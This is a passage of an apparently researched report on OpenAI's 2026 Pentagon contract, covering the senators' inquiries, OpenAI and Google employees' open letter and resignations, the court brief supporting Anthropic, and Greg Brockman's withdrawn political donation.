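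He had practical reasons to calm things down. In the same statement he offered to keep supplying the Pentagon with Claude at nominal cost for as long as it needed, and called recent talks with officials productive. Emil Michael then posted on X that there was "no active" negotiation with Anthropic.

Altman made his "bad for society" remark at the Morgan Stanley conference on the day of the apology. Nolan read it as a veiled reply to the "dictator-style praise" line. If she was right, the two chief executives were arguing that week more about loyalty to Trump than about who chooses targets.

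### The Pentagon, Congress and xAI

The Pentagon comments published alongside Altman's remarks were about Claude. ABC's story in The Pulse of NH quotes Sean Parnell's demand for access to Claude, posted the week before, and a spokesperson's refusal to discuss reports about Claude in Iran. The Pentagon did not say in either comment whether it agreed with Altman's account of what it wanted from OpenAI.

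Altman met a group of senators on March 12. According to Inside Telecom, they asked him about surveillance and about AI's role in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat who was there, said, "There's got to be guardrails in place." The article doesn't mention any questions about the all-hands.

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, began investigating the deal on March 23. She wrote to Altman that he seemed to have given Hegseth and other officials "free rein" to spy on Americans or build autonomous weapons. Her office's announcement, *Warren Opens Investigation into Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic As National Security Risk* (2026), quotes Altman's March 2 post but nothing he said on March 3.

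Two days later six Democratic senators, including Kelly, wrote to OpenAI, xAI and four other companies. *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies’ Engagements* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) contains the letter. In a question very close to Altman's subject, the senators asked whether each company's usage policy lets it "control, oversee, second-guess, impede, or intervene in" the Pentagon's military judgments, decisions or operations.

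They didn't cite Altman, and they may have had the Pentagon's accusation against Anthropic in mind. If every company answered no, it would be harder for the Pentagon to argue that a usage policy amounts to a veto. They also asked whether engineers with security clearances have a way to report possible misuse to company leaders without clearances. If they don't, OpenAI's executives might never learn about a use that broke the contract.

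Altman had argued for deferring to elected officials, but the six senators were more willing than he was to let suppliers judge how the military uses their products. They wrote that Anthropic had been exercising its "prerogative" to ensure that the Pentagon used its products "lawfully, ethically, and appropriately". Like Altman, they thought the final rules should come from the democratic process, and they named Congress as the body responsible. Until Congress acts, they considered it reasonable for companies to set their own controls. Six senators can't make policy for the Pentagon, however, and they were defending limits on products, not a company's right to call off a strike.

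The letter's question about when each company would "acquiesce to any unlawful uses" of its product also gave xAI a chance to answer Altman's prediction. Business Today, Newser and Tom's Guide repeated the prediction without a response from xAI. "We'll do whatever you want" was Altman's guess at xAI's attitude rather than a description of its contract. He had some basis for the guess, because xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" before OpenAI did. But OpenAI accepted the same standard, which doesn't permit unlawful uses.

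Comparing the two contracts would be a better test. In a July 6 letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) asked how xAI's February terms differed from those of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May announcement. The eight included OpenAI and xAI, which was by then part of SpaceX. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February 28, and whether the Pentagon was using AI to select targets. She complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful details despite her earlier request, and gave Hegseth until July 20 to reply.

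## What influence did OpenAI's employees have over the military work?

OpenAI's employees probably helped strengthen the limits on surveillance in the Pentagon contract, but there is no public evidence that they changed how the military used the company's models. They signed an open letter, criticized the deal on X and questioned Altman about it, and at least one resigned. Some also supported Anthropic in court. Nearly all of this pressure was about the terms of the deal, so it was compatible with Altman's statement that staff "don't get to weigh in" on Iran or Venezuela.

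### The open letter

Employees of Google and OpenAI were already signing the letter "We Will Not Be Divided" the day before OpenAI announced its deal. They asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic had ruled out the same two uses. "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in," the signers wrote of the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The organizers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. They verified signatures but let people sign anonymously.

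The letter gained signatures quickly, and outlets counted them at different times. The Decoder's total was slightly higher than Axios's first count, and the total in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* was more than twice as high. The only later breakdown by company comes from a blog, Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). A blog is a weak source, but its OpenAI figure is consistent with The Atlantic's count of nearly 100, which Hvylya relayed. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that the total was near 900 by March 10.

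| When | Google signers | OpenAI signers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 26, 5:30 p.m. Pacific time | More than 160 | More than 40 | Axios |
| Undated early count | 175 | Nearly 50 | The Decoder |
| Undated, probably February 27 | Almost 400 | The rest of a total above 450 | Engadget |
| February 28 | 573 | 93 | Mr Branding |
| March 10 | No split given; nearly 900 in total | No split given | Nolan |

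The number of OpenAI signers roughly doubled between Thursday evening and Saturday. OpenAI announced its deal late on Friday, so some of the new signers may have been reacting to it, but nobody published counts often enough to show how many.

Axios reported that OpenAI had fewer than 10,000 employees and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had nearly 200,000. Based on the February 28 figures, OpenAI employees were at least three times as likely as Alphabet employees to have signed the letter. The signers were still a small minority at OpenAI, roughly 2 percent if the company had about 4,500 employees, as later reports suggested. Others may have agreed with the letter but kept quiet, or may have supported the deal.

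OpenAI's staff had once forced a decision by acting almost unanimously. In November 2023, after the board fired Altman, 738 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within days. The passages reporters quoted from the 2026 letter contain no threat to leave.

The signers were also probably too late to influence the deal. Altman contacted Emil Michael at the Pentagon the day after Anthropic received its ultimatum, and the two sides had a framework within 24 hours, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder summarized. The framework therefore dates from about February 26, the day Axios counted about 40 OpenAI signatures. Altman told staff about the emerging deal the following afternoon, hours before he announced it.

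OpenAI could argue that it respected the substance of the letter, since its red lines cover both uses. But the signers had also asked the companies to hold out together, and OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard that Anthropic had refused.

### What employees said in public

Leo Gao, who works on keeping AI models aligned with human values, described the contract's guardrails as "not really operative except as window dressing", according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*. That is a fair description of several published clauses, which exclude only what law or Pentagon policy already restricts, but it is less fair to the safety stack, which OpenAI says it controls at its own discretion.

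His colleague Boaz Barak defended the deal. Answering questions on X for the company, he said people at Anthropic "had unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff", Kahn reported. Barak thought AI companies would always depend to some extent on how the Pentagon interpreted a contract. He therefore agreed with Gao that contract language offers limited protection, but he had more faith in the technical controls.

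Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, posted on the morning of March 2 that he didn't "think this deal was worth it". Nolan reported that the post drew nearly 500,000 views. McLaughlin later called the internal discussion "overwhelming" and said he was proud to work somewhere "where people can speak their mind". His experience counts against the idea that OpenAI was silencing its staff, at least before the all-hands.

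According to Gold, Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety, wanted "independent legal counsel" to analyze the new language in the amendment Altman announced that night. She reposted legal analyses that supported OpenAI's account and others that called the wording "weasel language", Gold reported. Other employees and outside analysts wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and report back to concerned staff. This would have given employees a modest but useful power, because they couldn't judge the safeguards from a few published paragraphs. OpenAI has said that government rules prevent it from publishing the full contract, but lawyers with security clearances could review it privately without publication. No outlet has reported that OpenAI arranged such a review.

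These posts came from people willing to argue with their employer under their own names, so they don't show what the typical employee thought. Gold interviewed a current employee who asked for anonymity and described a more mixed mood. This person said that many colleagues "really respect" Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon, and that many also accept that OpenAI should support the government as the US competes with China in AI. They thought the company had rushed a very important contract. The employee attributed part of the frustration to how leaders had communicated the deal and how people saw it.

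That is one person's impression of a company with thousands of staff, and no outlet published a poll. But it is plausible, and it would help explain why so few people resigned. On March 2, Altman offered an apology and better wording, which can satisfy someone who supports military work in principle but dislikes the haste.

People sometimes confused protesters' views with those of employees. On the Monday after the deal, chalk messages such as "Where are your redlines?" covered the sidewalk outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices. Activists wrote them, according to news reports and social media posts cited by Gold, but she added that many people inside the building shared some of the same feelings.

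### Did staff pressure produce the March 2 amendment?

Altman revised the contract after a weekend of complaints from employees, customers and legal experts, and it is hard to separate the employees' influence from that of the others. But he paid close attention to staff. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reports that he sent his explanation to employees before posting it on X. Kahn thought some of the executives' posts over the weekend were meant to calm OpenAI's own workers. The Information reported that Altman, Barak and Katrina Mulligan also explained the deal internally to worried employees in more detail.

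Customers were also pressuring Altman. The Information, citing TechCrunch, reported a surge in ChatGPT uninstalls that weekend. The Decoder mentioned both employees and departing users, but wrote that the size of OpenAI's retreat probably had more to do with leaks about how actively the company had pursued the deal while Anthropic was still negotiating.

The amendment's content is better evidence of what prompted it than its timing. Its main addition covers personal data that the government buys from brokers. Skeptics had pointed out this gap to OpenAI's executives during the question session on X. Mulligan replied, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets," and pointed to the contract's general ban on mass domestic surveillance. Two days later, OpenAI had agreed on language about purchased data. She was right that OpenAI can't stop the purchases,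 but it could ask the Pentagon not to use OpenAI's models to process the data.

The named employees who criticized the deal before the amendment mostly didn't get what they wanted. Gao objected to the phrase "all lawful purposes", which stayed in the contract. McLaughlin doubted that the deal was worth making, and OpenAI kept it. The signers of the open letter had worried about both surveillance and autonomous weapons. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI welcomed the new surveillance terms but pointed out that the amendment did nothing about weapons.

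Noam Brown, a prominent OpenAI researcher, said the original wording left too many questions open about the new kinds of surveillance AI makes possible, and that the revision addressed this. He still thought people's safety shouldn't depend on trusting AI companies or intelligence agencies, and wanted democratic oversight before those agencies got access. He also planned to get more involved in OpenAI's policy work because he believed researchers needed a voice in it.

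Outside criticism therefore explains what the amendment covers at least as well as staff pressure does. Staff pressure may better explain how quickly it came, since Altman had to face his employees at an all-hands the next day. The Pentagon seems to have found the change easy to accept, if an official was sincere in telling Axios that the added language showed the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place." A demand to remove "all lawful purposes" would have been a much harder test of employees' influence.

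### The all-hands and its aftermath

Employees could question Altman directly on March 3, though their questions remain private. Tom's Guide took the leaked transcript as a sign that the concerns behind the open letter remained, which is plausible. There is no report that Altman changed the contract because of something an employee said at the meeting.

While some OpenAI employees were angry with Altman that day, Gold reported that others were frustrated with observers who portrayed Anthropic as heroic, when it had worked with the Pentagon and Palantir for years and attracted little scrutiny. They had a point, since the military had reportedly used Claude in both operations Altman mentioned.

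None of the employees Gold quoted responded to the lines about Iran and Venezuela. It is unclear from the published accounts whether staff took the remarks as a rebuke or as a routine description of how defense contracts work.

### Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation

Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware at OpenAI, announced her resignation on March 7 over the Pentagon deal's safeguards and the process behind it. In posts on X and LinkedIn, she wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got." She also thought OpenAI had announced the agreement before defining the guardrails well enough, according to NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

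She wrote that AI "has an important role in national security" and wasn't opposed to military work as such. She didn't attack Altman either. *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes her as writing, "This was about principle, not people," and she expressed "deep respect for Sam and the team".

She didn't mention the all-hands, Iran or Venezuela in any of her published statements. She resigned four days after the meeting and may well have heard what Altman said, but the reasons she gave were about the deal. They are also compatible with his position on operational decisions, because she wanted judges to oversee surveillance and humans to authorize killing, and didn't ask for OpenAI to do either.

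OpenAI told NPR that the agreement "creates a workable path for responsible national security uses of AI" and described its red lines as "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons." That promise is broader than the published clauses. The company also acknowledged that people had "strong views" and said it would keep discussing them with employees and others. It didn't address her complaint about deliberation, though Altman had already conceded that he rushed.

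Early reports overstated Kalinowski's role. On March 9 OpenAI issued a correction, which appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). The company said she was "not the head of all robotics" but handled hardware and operations within the Robotics Division, which Aditya Ramesh leads. Peter Welinder runs the separate Consumer Hardware Division. She was not a researcher. The correction makes her departure a less senior loss for OpenAI, but it doesn't affect her reasons for leaving.

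Nolan wrote on March 10 that OpenAI had lost "at least one staffer" over the controversy, and named only Kalinowski. The resignation embarrassed OpenAI and kept the story in the news for another week. But losing one employee wouldn't stop the company from supplying the Pentagon, and no reported change to the contract followed.

### The court brief for Anthropic

On March 9 a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed an amicus brief (a submission from people who aren't parties to a case) supporting Anthropic's challenge to its supply-chain risk designation. They filed it within hours of Anthropic filing its two lawsuits. The 37 signers, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, warned that punishing a leading American AI company would hurt the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness".

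The signers acted in a personal capacity. The headline of Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* could mislead readers, because the companies themselves didn't file the brief. For the OpenAI employees, it was also a fairly safe form of dissent. It put them at odds with the Pentagon but not with Altman, who had called the designation a very bad decision and was urging the government to drop it.

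Anthropic later won in that court, but the brief may have had little influence on the ruling. The judge ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, while the argument Nolan quoted from the brief was about competitiveness. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have changed OpenAI's contract.

### What happened at Google

Google is the best-known example of a technology company whose employees changed its military work. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven in 2018, Google let the drone-footage contract expire and published AI Principles saying it would not build technology designed to cause harm or surveillance tools that violated international norms. Nolan said only that the employees' objections contributed to the decision.

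The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon still got its drone analysis because Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. OpenAI's employees faced the same problem in 2026, since xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Getting one employer to quit can be enough for a protester who mainly wants a clear conscience, but preventing the military from using AI in a particular way requires the other suppliers to refuse too. That is why the signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" appealed to both companies at once.

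Google has since moved the other way, dropping its internal prohibition on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025. A year later, more than 100 of its AI employees asked Dean for the same red lines as Anthropic, the New York Times reported, according to The Decoder. As Google neared a classified deal, more than 560 employees asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. They included more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. They argued that the military could use Google's AI on classified systems for surveillance or autonomous weapons without employees finding out.

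Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon in April. In July, Alex Turner described in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* how he had tried to stop the deal from inside the company. He drafted a framework of red lines and oversight for government AI contracts and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in, and the company did not evaluate his proposal before signing.

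Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, stopped working the day after Google announced the contract, using sick leave and vacation time. She resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She also objected to Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military. Like Kalinowski, she left after her company had committed to its contract.

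Fewer people protested than in 2018, and Google had already abandoned the written principles that protesters might have held it to. Refusing the government had also become more dangerous, because it had just tried to cut Anthropic off from federal business for holding out. Google's managers may have given these changes different weight, but each made it easier to ignore the staff.

### Greg Brockman's donation

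OpenAI's employees seem to have had more success influencing a political donation. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation. In the fall of 2026, he told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

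Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, drew on internal Slack messages and credited the staff with the reversal. His account begins on June 1, four months before news of the reversal, when chief strategy officer Jason Kwon showed employees a blog post in advance. "Forced" may be too strong, since Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, attributed the reversal to an intense backlash more generally. Pressure from inside and outside the company therefore overlapped, as it had in March.

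The case still shows that employees can help change an OpenAI executive's mind on a political question when they keep pressing for months. But Brockman was deciding what to do with his own money and could reverse his decision alone, while Altman needed the Pentagon's agreement to change the military contract.
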